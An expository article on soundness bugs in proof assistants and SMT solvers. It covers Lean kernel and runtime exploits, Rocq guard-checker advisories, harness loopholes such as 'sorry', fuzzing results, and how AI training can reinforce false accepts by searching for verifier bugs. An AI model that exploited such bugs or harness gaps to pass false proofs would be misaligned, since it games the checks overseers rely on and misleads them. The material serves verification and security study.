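# Soundness bugs in proof assistants, SMT solvers and neural-network verifiers as targets for capable AI

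## What a verifier promises and what a soundness bug breaks

A formal verifier is a program that takes a claim written in a precise language and reports whether it holds. The claim may be a mathematical theorem or a statement about software, such as that a sorting routine always returns a sorted list. A verifier aims to cover every case by reasoning, whereas testing checks only some of them. A *soundness bug* is a fault that makes a verifier accept a false claim, as opposed to rejecting a true one.

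For a long time, mainly specialists used verifiers, to catch their own mistakes. AI developers now use them as training rewards. One example is AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which worked in the proof assistant Lean. Verifiers also check finished AI mathematics. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than seven hundred manuscripts of proofs by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean versions. Some researchers also propose using verifiers as safety gates that let an AI's code or actions through only with a proof attached. In all of these roles, people act on the verifier's answer without redoing the work, so a *false accept*, an instance of a verifier passing a false claim, may go unnoticed for a long time.

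### Three kinds of verifier

A *proof assistant* checks proofs that a person or a program has spelled out in full detail. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (which went by the name Coq until 2025) are among the best known. In Lean a proof is itself a piece of data, a *proof term*. Take the statement that "A and B" implies "B and A". One proof term for it is a function that receives a proof of A paired with a proof of B, and returns the two in the opposite order:

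`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Lean determines what this function produces and compares the result with the statement. If the function returned `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, the comparison would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* looks for values that satisfy every constraint in a list. Z3 and cvc5 are widely used examples. If x must be a whole number with x > 2 and x < 3, a solver returns "unsatisfiable", because no such number exists. If x may be any real number, it returns "satisfiable" and can return x = 2.5 as an example. To prove that a program never divides by zero, a verification tool encodes the conditions for a division by zero as constraints and uses the solver to look for inputs that satisfy them. "Unsatisfiable" then means that no input causes a division by zero, so the safety claim depends on this result.

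A *neural-network verifier* bounds a network's outputs over a region of inputs. It might be used to prove, for example, that a network gives the same label to every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a tiny amount per pixel. A toy network might take an input x between −1 and 1, compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) in two hidden units, and output their sum. A crude verifier bounds each unit separately between 0 and 1, so it concludes that the output lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound is correct but loose, because the output equals the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1.

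### Soundness, completeness and the proof of False

A verifier is *sound* if every claim it accepts is true, and *complete* if it accepts every true claim. The crude verifier above is sound but incomplete. It confirms that the output stays below 3, but it cannot confirm that the output stays below 1.5, which is also true. If a programming error made it report an upper limit of 0.9, it would be unsound, since x = 1 gives an output of 1.

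Users accept incompleteness in all of these tools. SMT solvers run out of time or return "unknown", and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system whose axioms a program can list proves every true statement about whole numbers. A verifier that fails to confirm something true wastes its user's time, but confirming something false defeats the purpose of using a verifier.

Kang and Kim turn this asymmetry into a theorem about an AI that proposes candidate proofs and a verifier that checks them, within some limit on the number of attempts. The pair is always correct when it answers "yes", but it wrongly answers "no" for infinitely many provable statements, and a better AI cannot change that. The theorem is about the mathematical relation between a sentence and a valid proof of it, whereas Lean is a program that people wrote to compute that relation. A soundness bug can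 make Lean accept an invalid proof, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a "yes" is correct.

The formal system also has to be *consistent*, meaning that it proves no contradiction. Consistency is weaker than soundness. For example, if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent", even though that axiom is false.

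Logicians write False for a contradiction, and an accepted proof of one is a *proof of False*. It is the worst thing that can happen to a proof assistant, because every other statement follows from it. Suppose that the verifier has accepted some statement A and also its negation, and let P be any statement at all:

1. A. (The verifier accepted it.)
2. A or P. (An "or" holds as soon as one side holds.)
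3. P. (The verifier also accepted not-A, which leaves only the other side.)

This works for any P, so a contradiction about strings of text can be used to "prove" a theorem about prime numbers. A bug in one part of the system can therefore undermine proofs in unrelated parts.

### From source text to kernel

Few people write proof terms by hand. The text they type passes through several stages, described in the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of Lean's reference manual. A parser turns characters into a syntax tree, and macros rewrite convenient notation into more basic notation. Then *elaboration* translates the user's text into Lean's much simpler core language. In the example above, the elaborator works out that h is a proof of "A and B" and that the angle brackets stand for the rule that builds an "and". It also runs *tactics*, which are commands that construct proofs step by step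 or search for them, and rewrites recursive definitions into forms that the core language allows. Users can extend nearly all of this because a Lean file may contain *metaprograms*, code that runs while Lean processes the file and can build statements and proofs.

The elaborator passes its output to the *kernel*, the small part of a proof assistant that checks finished proofs and that everything else relies on. Lean's kernel is a C++ program that does no searching. For each theorem, it infers what the submitted term proves and requires that this match the stated theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by ammkrn, explains this check for readers who want to write their own kernel. Lean should add the theorem to its established results only after the check passes.

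The elaborator also sends Lean functions to the compiler, which turns them into C code and then into fast machine code. The compiler gets a recursive function with its recursion intact, while the kernel gets the translated version. Programmers can also give the compiler a hand-optimized replacement for a function. So one function can exist in two forms, and the kernel does not check that they agree.

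### Why the kernel is small

Separating search from checking addresses an old worry that provers will grow too large for anyone to read in full, let alone vouch for. Developers keep adding automation, and, as *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) puts it, "one can always hack more features into the prover". *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes the two classic remedies.

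In 1972, Robin Milner's proof assistant Stanford LCF ran short of memory because it stored whole proofs on a computer that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proof steps. To prevent anyone from making up a theorem, he made "theorem" a protected data type. Its predefined values are the axioms, only the rules of inference can produce new values, and the programming language blocks every other way of constructing one. Isabelle and the HOL family of provers follow this *LCF approach*.

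The *de Bruijn criterion* instead requires the system to keep the low-level proof, so that a small separate program can check it. According to pqnelson, Henk Barendregt coined the term in 1997 in honour of the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. Rocq and Lean meet the criterion because their tactics produce proof terms. A sceptic can write a checker from scratch and needs to trust only that checker and the logic. The basic LCF design provides no proof to check separately, so the sceptic must trust the kernel, as Paulson says. He also insists that LCF is an alternative to the criterion and not, as people often think, a way of meeting it.

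Under either design, the code that searches for proofs does not have to be correct for the system to be sound. Lean's `grind` tactic, for example, is modelled on SMT solvers and combines several cooperating engines, and software this complicated is likely to contain errors. But `grind` produces ordinary proof terms for the kernel to check (slides from Lean, 2026), so the kernel should reject any incorrect proof that a bug in `grind` produces. When a stand-alone SMT solver answers "unsatisfiable" without giving a proof, there is no such check.

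Kernels can be small. HOL Light's has about 400 lines of code, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) found good reasons to believe that it had no bugs. Naskrecki's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a teaching system whose checker has 234 lines. However, *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) lists PVS, Mizar and ACL2 as proof assistants with no kernel at all. SMT solvers and neural-network verifiers mostly have none either, unless they output a *certificate*, a record of their reasoning that a simpler program can check.

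Kernels used for large projects tend to grow, though, often for the sake of speed. Isabelle's kernel runs several threads at once, and Roßkopf and Nipkow report that this once led to a soundness issue. Rocq has two fast evaluators for heavy computation inside proofs, and *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) notes that Rocq's developers have had to fix several critical bugs in them. Lean's kernel has special support for large whole numbers and text that a minimal kernel would not need.

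### What the trusted base still contains

The *trusted base* is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for an accepted result to be true. The idea comes from computer security, where, as *QED at Large* (2020) recounts, John Rushby introduced it in 1981: if the security of a whole system depends on only some of its parts, the effort can go into those. For a Lean proof, a list by the Lean developer Mario Carneiro, which ammkrn reproduces and extends, gives roughly the following:

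- the logic itself, including the kernel's special rules for numbers and text;
- the program that checks the proof, and the compiler or interpreter for the language in which its authors wrote it;
- the library that does arithmetic on very large numbers;
- the operating system, the firmware and the hardware.

The arithmetic library is easy to forget because it has nothing to do with logic. Lean uses GMP, a standard library for arithmetic on large numbers. In August 2026, Lean's developers began to require GMP 6.3.0 or newer because older versions contain bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in corner cases. The portable Linux releases had used GMP 6.1.2 until then, according to the release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026). On the items at the bottom of the list, *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* concedes that there is "no fully satisfactory answer" to someone who doubts the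 compiler, the operating system or the machine.

The claim that nobody needs to trust the elaborator and the tactics holds only when a separate checker reads a *proof export*, a plain data file of definitions and proofs with no executable code. ammkrn warns that without an export, users also trust the parser, the elaborator and the rest of Lean outside the kernel. Metaprograms normally run in the same process as the kernel, where a hostile one can tamper with the kernel's surroundings without producing a proof at all. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that only such a metaprogram could use. According to the notes to version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), hostile metaprograms in that situation already had "other, blunter, ways" to get bad proofs accepted.

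### Four failures that reports mix up

"Lean accepted a wrong proof" can describe four events that differ in where the fault lies and therefore in what would have caught it.

A **kernel bug** is an error in the code that checks proofs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because it failed to check part of certain type definitions. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* calls this an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July, and the developers released a fix the same day.

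A **bug outside the kernel** can sit in the compiler, in the runtime system that manages memory, or in the arithmetic library. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. Lean's native evaluation option lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code. The security firm's researchers used it to prove that the same string was both empty and not empty, and from this contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is true, so the false accept was the contradiction about strings. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in version 4.34.0-rc1.

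Some false accepts happen without any fault in the verifier. The *harness* is the set of scripts around a verifier that decide whether a submission counts as a success, and a **harness loophole** is a gap in those scripts. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. If a theorem relies on a lemma whose proof is `sorry`, the editor still shows the check marks of success beside the theorem. Users can find such gaps by listing the axioms behind a theorem, as Lean's manual advises. A grading script that skips this step will pass a submission whose main lemma has no proof. The kernel is not at fault, since the theorem does follow from the lemma. Naskrecki reports a case from Lambda Lab, a sibling of his teaching system. Its interactive builder reported success on a law of classical logic that it should not have accepted, because the software relied on the tactic layer's report that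 the proof was complete.

In a **misformalization**, every program works as intended and the proof is valid, but the formal statement does not mean what its readers think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no *positive* whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so someone who forgets the word "positive" has written a false statement, and Lean will correctly accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a disproof. Definitions carry the same risk. A theorem about multiplication means little if the formal definition of multiplication does not describe multiplication, a case that *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) imagines. A misformalization can also be deliberate. In a discussion of AI-written proofs on the Lean community's chat server, Rute (2025) mentions inconsistent variables placed before a theorem, and ammkrn mentions look-alike characters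 that hide a changed definition.

Only the first two are soundness bugs. A second kernel by other authors can catch a kernel bug, and often a runtime or arithmetic bug too, if it does not share the faulty part. It cannot catch a misformalization, because every correct checker will accept it. Catching a misformalization takes a human reader. Paulson argues for legible proofs partly because a reader can notice that the steps of a proof do not follow the expected line of reasoning when a definition is wrong.

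Real incidents can fall into more than one category. The string bug was in the compiled code, but the bogus proof of Fermat's theorem also contained an extra axiom that recorded the use of native evaluation. A harness that allowed only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proof, so whether the bug led to a false accept depended on which axioms the harness allowed.

### Why it matters who wrote the proof

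Soundness bugs have turned up in many proof assistants over the decades, including Isabelle and Rocq, yet mathematicians reasonably kept trusting machine-checked results. People who want to prove a true theorem try to write correct proofs, and a correct proof rarely involves the unusual cases that the checker gets wrong. Rocq's developers account for this in their list of critical bugs, which *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* notes rates each bug by whether a user could exploit it by accident.

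An example with invented numbers shows why that phrase matters. Suppose a flaw affects one in ten million of the definitions people write for ordinary reasons, and all users together write a million definitions a year. They will meet the flaw about once a decade. Those odds don't apply to someone who searches the kernel's source code for a missing check, because they can choose what to write and need only one definition that triggers the flaw. Another bug that Lean's developers fixed in August 2026 fits this pattern. It involved a 32-bit counter that overflows only when a program holds more than two billion references to a single object, which takes a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. Hardly anyone would trigger the overflow by accident, but according to Lean's notes, someone could deliberately extend it into a proof of False.

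In 2022 Paulson considered real misconduct, such as a contractor faking the verification of an operating system, and wrote that designing a proof assistant to resist an imagined attacker "smacks of paranoia". Lean's developers now plan for attackers. The guidance on validating proofs in Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for the strictest checks.

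The label "malicious" describes how to treat a proof, so it can apply even when nobody intended to cheat. A training process that generates many attempts and reinforces whatever the verifier passes will reinforce false accepts along with real proofs. It therefore searches for bugs whether or not the model has any notion of cheating. Rute (2025), in an earlier discussion of a Lean bug that a DeepSeek model had run into, pointed out that the bad step may have looked like legitimate reasoning to the model.

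In the same exchange he doubted that there would always be another bug to find, because a well-designed check depends on only a small amount of heavily inspected code. He may eventually be proved right, but between 22 July and 21 August 2026 Lean's developers published three releases that fixed soundness bugs in the kernel, and people working with AI models helped find bugs that each release fixed.

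## How proof assistants come to accept a proof of False

People found proofs of False in proof assistants long before they could use AI to look for them. The recorded rate ranges from zero to one or more a year, depending on the system.

### The record by system

Rocq's record is the best documented. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021), from a project to prove a version of Rocq's kernel correct, reports that accepted proofs of False come to light at least once a year. It attributes them to the implementation, not the design. The developers also keep a list of critical bugs. Debian's copy for version 8.20, *critical-bugs.md*, has 49 fixed and six unfixed entries since version 8.0, released in 2004. That is between two and three a year, although not every entry leads to a proof of False. A few affect only Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, or the command that lists a theorem's axioms.

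Paulson counts about one soundness bug a decade in Isabelle. His count includes a 2025 bug in normalisation by evaluation, which simplifies an expression by translating it into program code, running the code and translating the result back.

Carneiro (2024) writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug against the Lean 3 kernel in its entire release history. Lean 4 extended that kernel, mostly for speed, and this introduced some soundness bugs.

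Metamath is a proof system so simple that its verifiers do little more than substitute strings of symbols. Even so, a commenter on Hacker News claims to have found soundness bugs in a couple of its major verifiers. The comment gives no details, so it is weak evidence on its own.

These figures count the bugs that people found and reported, which depends on more than how many bugs there are, so they don't directly rank the designs. Another commenter in the same thread does treat them as a ranking, arguing that Isabelle and HOL Light are old and heavily used, so a low error rate probably reflects their small kernels. Kernel size may be part of the explanation, and it varies between systems. Broekhoff (2025), in *Don't trust, verify*, puts Rocq's kernel at about 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 of C, against about 6,500 lines of C++ for Lean's.

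The Metamath commenter gives the main reasons. Users find some bugs by accident when they do something unusual, so the number of reports grows with the number of users and the range of features they try. People find other bugs only by reading the source code to look for holes, so finding these depends on whether the code is available and how many people read it.

Mizar, a proof assistant with a long history and a small team, is the clearest example. Its source code was closed to the public for most of that history. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) describes a line-by-line rewrite of Mizar's checker that uncovered four separate proofs of False. Mizar's developers fixed the bugs behind all four in version 8.1.14. Before the rewrite, comparing Mizar with Rocq by published bug reports would have led to the wrong conclusion about their soundness.

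Rocq's list also suggests that the rate of reported bugs depends on how hard people look, since one developer, Gaëtan Gilbert, found or helped to find 13 of the 55. Bugs can remain in the code for years, and one that dates from May 2006 lasted until August 2019. Carneiro argues that ordinary testing doesn't help much because soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never thought of the error condition and so wrote no test for it.

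The same caution applies to Lean 4's recent record. One OpenAI researcher using internal models found all three soundness bugs that Lean (2026) lists in the notes to version 4.34.0. A burst of discoveries like that mostly reflects a change in how hard people are looking.

### Where kernels go wrong

The bugs cluster in a few areas where the kernel has to do something more complicated than apply a rule of logic.

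Users define an *inductive type* by listing the ways to build its members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. From each definition the kernel generates a *recursor*, which is the rule for proving things about all members by induction and for computing with them. The kernel must also refuse definitions that lead to a paradox. Suppose that each member of a type T contains a function that turns any member of T into a proof of False:

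1. Given a member x of T, take out its function and apply it to x itself. The result is a proof of False.
2. Step 1 describes a function that turns any member of T into a proof of False, which is all that anyone needs to build a member of T.
3. Apply the function from step 1 to the new member. This proves False outright.

A kernel can easily reject this T. Checking is harder when T occurs inside another type, as in a tree that contains a list of smaller trees, or when several types refer to one another. Lean 3 rewrote such definitions into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. Carneiro says that this was inefficient and did not cover every case, so Lean 4 moved the work into the kernel. The Collatz "disproof" of July 2026 worked because the kernel lacked a check on type definitions. In August, Lean's developers tightened the rules again (#14582), because a computation step could erase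 an improper use of the new type and so conceal it.

Termination is a problem for any system with recursive functions. If functions could run forever, someone could define a proof of False as "whatever this definition returns", and the types would match. Rocq therefore has a *guard checker*, which accepts a recursive function only if every call to itself is on a smaller piece of the input. No program can decide in general whether another program stops, so the guard checker has to rely on rules that recognize common safe patterns. Those rules have to cover many ways of writing a recursion, and recent security advisories show how they fail:

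- VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* concerns functions that call one another. The guard checker looks for arguments that stay the same throughout, but it examined only the calls that each function makes to itself. An argument could grow with every call from one function to another and still count as constant.
- VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* concerns a function that passes itself as an argument to a second recursive function, which then calls it on something that isn't a smaller piece of the input.
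- VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* concerns the record of a type's structure that the guard checker uses. Rewriting along an equality between types can alter this record, and the checker does not examine it again.

Version 9.2.0 fixes the bugs in the first two advisories but not the last. Lean's kernel has no guard checker, because it allows recursion only through recursors. As Carneiro points out, this moves the complexity into the code that generates the recursors.

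*Universe levels* prevent a relative of Russell's paradox, in which a type of all types that contains itself leads to a proof of False. Rocq and Lean arrange types in numbered levels, with each level belonging to the one above. Users rarely write the numbers. Instead, the system infers constraints, such as "this level must be below that one", and checks that they are consistent. Losing a single constraint can be enough to allow a paradox, and the system can lose one in many places. From 2006 to 2019, Rocq had a bug in template polymorphism, a feature that lets one definition be used at several levels. The feature failed to collect some of the constraints, and Rocq's developers judged that users had a moderate risk of triggering the bug by chance. Three releases of version 8.10 also wrongly simplified the level "Set+2" to "Set+1".

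Modules create more opportunities for soundness bugs because they let someone write a development against an interface and supply the details later. The kernel must then check that the details match the interface, including its universe constraints. A reviewer of Rocq's kernel, in the forum thread *Coq trusted kernel code size*, called modules "fuzzy" and template polymorphism "outright broken". In versions 8.2 to 8.4, Rocq did not save some of a module's universe constraints in its compiled files. Enrico Tassi discovered this when he ran coqchk on a large mathematical library, and the developers noted that users could exploit the bug by mistake.

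VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* describes a more recent module bug. Users can switch off universe checking inside a module. When the module closed, Rocq restored the main setting but not a second copy of it, so Rocq reported that the check was on while the kernel behaved as if it were off. Fedora's packages of Rocq 9.3.0 contain the fix, according to Red Hat's *Bug 2523147* (2026).

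The largest group on Rocq's list, 19 of the 49 fixed bugs, has to do with speed. These bugs were in the programs that evaluate expressions to check whether they are equal. In the basic definition of the natural numbers, a million is a million successors of zero, and multiplying such numbers is too slow to be practical. Kernels therefore use the computer's own arithmetic, and Rocq can also compile expressions to faster code. Each shortcut has to agree with the slow definition on every input. In Rocq 8.5, the translation into compiled code could give two different names the same spelling, which a user could exploit to make True and False the same.

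Mizar had a soundness bug in its algebra because it stored exponents as signed 32-bit integers and did not check for overflow. Squaring x 32 times gives x to the power 2³², but the stored exponent wraps around to zero. After a further multiplication by x², Mizar treated x to the power 2³² + 2 as equal to x². The two are unequal whenever x is greater than 1, so this is a contradiction.

New features often cause bugs in all of these areas. In the forum thread *What do you think of axioms?*, a contributor recalls that two critical bugs turned up soon after Rocq gained primitive projections, a faster way to read a field of a record. Lean 4 also added primitive projections, as well as built-in large numbers and nested inductive types. Its developers fixed a soundness bug in the projections (#14807) in August 2026.

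### How a cache led to a proof of False in Lean

Kernels also store the results of earlier work, because comparing large expressions takes time. A kernel can then use a stored result where it does not apply. In one such bug, which Lean's developers fixed as #14806 in August 2026, every result from the faulty cache was arguably correct.

The cache belonged to the kernel's equality test, `is_def_eq`, which checks whether two expressions are equal by computation and a few built-in rules, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. In Lean's theory this equality is *transitive*: if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. But no program can decide it in every case, so the test, though sound, is incomplete and sometimes returns "false" for expressions that are equal.

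An incomplete test need not be transitive. Broekhoff gives an example with a function φ that counts down from a number and returns a type. Besides the number, φ takes a proof that the countdown ends, and the kernel can carry out a step only when this proof has a particular explicit form. Consider three expressions:

- v0 is φ applied to 1 and a proof that is not in the explicit form.
- v1 is φ applied to 1 and a proof of the same fact in the explicit form.
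- v2 is the result of carrying out one step of v1, which is φ applied to 0 and a proof for the rest of the countdown.

The test returns "true" for v0 and v1, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, and for v1 and v2, because v1 computes to v2. It returns "false" for v0 and v2, because the kernel cannot carry out a step in computing v0, and comparing the two expressions part by part, it finds a 1 in one and a 0 in the other.

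Lean's kernel stored its successful comparisons in a *union-find*, a data structure that sorts items into groups. Whenever two expressions passed the test, the kernel merged their groups, and from then on any two members of a group counted as equal. This saves work, but it makes the test transitive after the fact. The order of the comparisons then matters:

| Comparison, in order | With the union-find | With a plain cache |
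|---|---|---|
| v0 and v2 | false | false |
| v0 and v1 | true | true |
| v1 and v2 | true | true |
| v0 and v2 again | true | false |

The last "true" is correct in the theory, where v0 and v2 are equal. This step relies on a property called unique typing, which Carneiro once thought he had proved but now lists as a conjecture because he found an error in the proof. Someone who checked only that every "true" was justified would have found nothing wrong with the union-find.

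The equality test caused damage because its answer could change. When a user defines an inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor with two parts: a type, which states what the recursor proves, and a computation rule, which determines what it returns. The two must match, but they may not if the equality test returns "false" while the kernel is working on one part and "true" while it is working on the other. According to the version 4.33.1 notes (Lean, 2026), a crafted input used the changing answers to build a recursor whose type and rule disagreed. The kernel then installed the recursor without checking it again.

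Such a disagreement could occur in the recursor for the natural numbers. In a proof by induction, the user supplies a step that turns a proof for n into a proof for n + 1. Suppose the recursor's type is correct but its rule doesn't pass the proof for n to this step. At n + 1, the result should then be a proof according to its type, but the rule returns a function that still needs the proof for n. Lean's notes give a missing induction hypothesis like this one as their example of a bad recursor. The kernel's guarantee no longer holds once an expression's type doesn't describe its value, and the crafted input went on to derive False.

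The fix replaced the union-find with a plain cache that stores each result under the exact pair of expressions. The cached results for (v0, v1) and (v1, v2) then don't affect the test on (v0, v2), which always returns "false". The kernel has to repeat some comparisons that the union-find would have skipped, but the result again depends only on the two expressions being compared. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits for the bug. The independent Rust checker nanoda and Joachim Breitner's new tool lean-inductive-models both rejected them.

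### Faults beneath and beside the kernel

A kernel with correct logic can still give wrong results if the software under it fails. Lean's kernel relies on the same runtime system as other Lean programs. The runtime counts the references to each object to determine when it can free the object's memory.

The 32-bit reference count could overflow after about two billion references (#14838). When it wrapped around, the runtime could free an object that the kernel was still using. The kernel would then keep reading that memory after other data had replaced the object, and an attacker who controlled the new data could use this to produce a proof of False. Version 4.33.1 fixes the bug by freezing the count when it overflows, so that the runtime never frees the object.

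Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected. Lean4Lean, Carneiro's separate checker, doesn't have this protection because it is written in Lean. Carneiro acknowledges that there are reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent verifier, and dependence on Lean's runtime is a good one.

Old versions of GMP, the library for arithmetic on very large numbers, raise a similar issue. If GMP returns a wrong product, the kernel accepts a false equation even though its own code has no error. According to Lean's notes, independent checkers that don't depend on GMP will catch this. Lean now requires a minimum version of GMP (#14833), but anyone who builds Lean can override the check or switch to Lean's own arithmetic. The developers also limited the numbers that the kernel will compute to 128 MB each by default (#14849), which keeps them within the range where GMP has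 been used heavily.

Kiran Gopinathan found another runtime fault in April 2026, while testing a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on his site kirancodes.me, describes how an AI agent ran the program on more than 105 million generated inputs (*fuzzing*). The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a *heap overflow* in the runtime function that allocates byte arrays. The function adds 24 bytes of overhead to the requested size. If the request is close to the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps around to about 23, and the program then writes far past the end of a tiny block of memory.

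The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote. He did not turn it into a proof of False, so it is evidence of a weakness in the trusted base, not of a false accept. He also writes that every Lean proof assumes the runtime is correct. That is true of proofs checked only with Lean itself, but nanoda can check an exported proof without Lean's runtime.

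The string-slicing bug that Trail of Bits used for its "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem was also outside the kernel, but an independent checker handles it differently. The string-slicing function had two faults. About three hours after the report, Lean's developers merged a fix for the first, which could make the function read memory that the runtime had already freed (#14687). They took five days to fix the second, a mismatch between the function's logical definition and its compiled code (#14717).

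The result of the string calculation entered the proof as an extra axiom, so no independent checker would have repeated the calculation. A checker that accepted this false axiom would have correctly accepted everything that followed from it, so a second checker helps only if the user sets it to reject the axiom.

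## SMT solvers: wrong "unsatisfiable" answers and the certificates that catch them

Unlike a kernel, an SMT solver searches for the answer itself, and it normally returns only a verdict. Program verifiers such as Dafny, F* and Verus (for Rust programs) rely on these verdicts. The solvers are also much larger than kernels. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5.

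### How a safe program becomes an unsatisfiable formula

Consider a two-line program whose input x is a whole number. The caller promises that x is not negative.

```
y = x + 1
z = 100 / y
```

The only thing that can go wrong is a division by zero. To rule it out, a verifier describes a run in which it happens and asks the solver to find one:

- x ≥ 0 (the caller's promise)
- y = x + 1 (the first line)
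- y = 0 (the failure)

No whole numbers satisfy all three constraints, so the correct answer is "unsatisfiable" and the program is safe. Without the caller's promise, the first constraint disappears and the program is unsafe. The solver should then answer "satisfiable" and give x = −1 as an example.

Real queries are much longer. Shah and colleagues show one from a Verus function that computes an upper bound for a list of numbers. The function contains a loop, so the programmer must supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds at the start of every pass. In this case, the invariant is that the current bound is at least as large as every number seen so far. Verus then generates separate queries to show that the invariant holds at the beginning, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the final result. The query about preserving the invariant fits in fewer than 30 lines when simplified,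 but the original has about 6,000 because Verus adds many axioms about vectors and other standard constructs.

Suppose the solver wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" on the unsafe version of the two-line program. The verifier then passes a program that crashes when x = −1, and nothing in the output suggests a problem. A wrong "satisfiable" on the safe version doesn't cause a false accept, and is easier to detect because the solver normally supplies values for x and y, which anyone can put into the formula to see that they don't satisfy it. Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020) therefore call only wrong "unsatisfiable" answers critical in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*. Most other papers on solver testing count both kinds of wrong answer as soundness bugs, so their totals overstate the number that could lead a verifier to pass a faulty program.

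### What fuzzing found in 2020

A fuzzer feeds generated formulas to a solver. Crashes are easy to notice, but recognizing a wrong answer requires some way of knowing the right one. Three tools from 2020 detected wrong answers in different ways.

Mansur and colleagues built STORM, which generates formulas with a known solution. It assigns a value to each variable in an existing formula, breaks the formula into pieces, and works out whether each piece is true under those values. It then combines the pieces into new formulas with "and" and "not", and negates any result that is false. The chosen values satisfy every formula STORM generates, so an "unsatisfiable" answer is always wrong. In tests on seven solvers, STORM found 29 such bugs in three of them, and developers had fixed 19 by the time of the paper.

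One of these bugs was in an optional simplification step in Z3. Mansur and colleagues reduced the formula that revealed it to three constraints on two true-or-false variables: "not B", "not (not-A and B)", and "A". Making A true and B false satisfies all three, but Z3 answered "unsatisfiable". It did not make this mistake on the logically equivalent formula "not B and A".

YinYang, which Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, introduced, merges two formulas whose answers are already known. The tool's documentation, yinyang's *Fusion*, gives the general method. As an example, take the satisfiable formulas x > 3 and y < 10. Add a new variable z = x + y, and replace x in the first formula with z − y:

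z − y > 3 and y < 10

The values x = 4 and y = 0 satisfy the original formulas, so y = 0 and z = 4 satisfy the merged one. The solver now has to reason jointly about two variables that were unrelated before. YinYang can also merge two unsatisfiable formulas into another unsatisfiable one, which tests for wrong "satisfiable" answers. In four months it found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4 (the predecessor of cvc5), including 29 soundness bugs.

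OpFuzz, a tool written in 212 lines of Python, replaces an operator in a formula with another that accepts the same types of input, such as ">" with "=". It then compares two solvers' answers to the new formula, so the right answer doesn't have to be known in advance. Z3 wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" for one of these formulas, which requires both 2a/a and a/a to equal 1. The formula is satisfiable because the standard input language for SMT solvers lets a division by zero take any value. If a is 0, both fractions become 0/0, which may equal 1.

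*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) reports that OpFuzz found 819 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4 in a year of testing. Of these, 501 were crashes, 184 were soundness bugs (157 in Z3 and 27 in CVC4), and 102 were *invalid models*, where the solver supplies values that do not satisfy the formula. Before the fuzzing campaigns began, people had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 over more than three years, and fewer than 50 in CVC4 over more than eight. As with proof assistants, the number of known bugs depended heavily on how hard people had looked. The project's website, testsmt, now lists 386 soundness bugs in Z3, of which developers have fixed 256, and 77 in CVC4 and cvc5, of which they have fixed 68.

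It is less clear how many of these bugs could affect a program verifier, since a verifier generates its own formulas and a fuzzer's can be very strange. But some of the fuzzers' formulas are realistic. When Mansur and colleagues reported the simplification bug, a Z3 developer assumed that the formula came from a tool he had written for his doctoral thesis. Of OpFuzz's 819 bugs, 489 appeared in the solvers' default settings.

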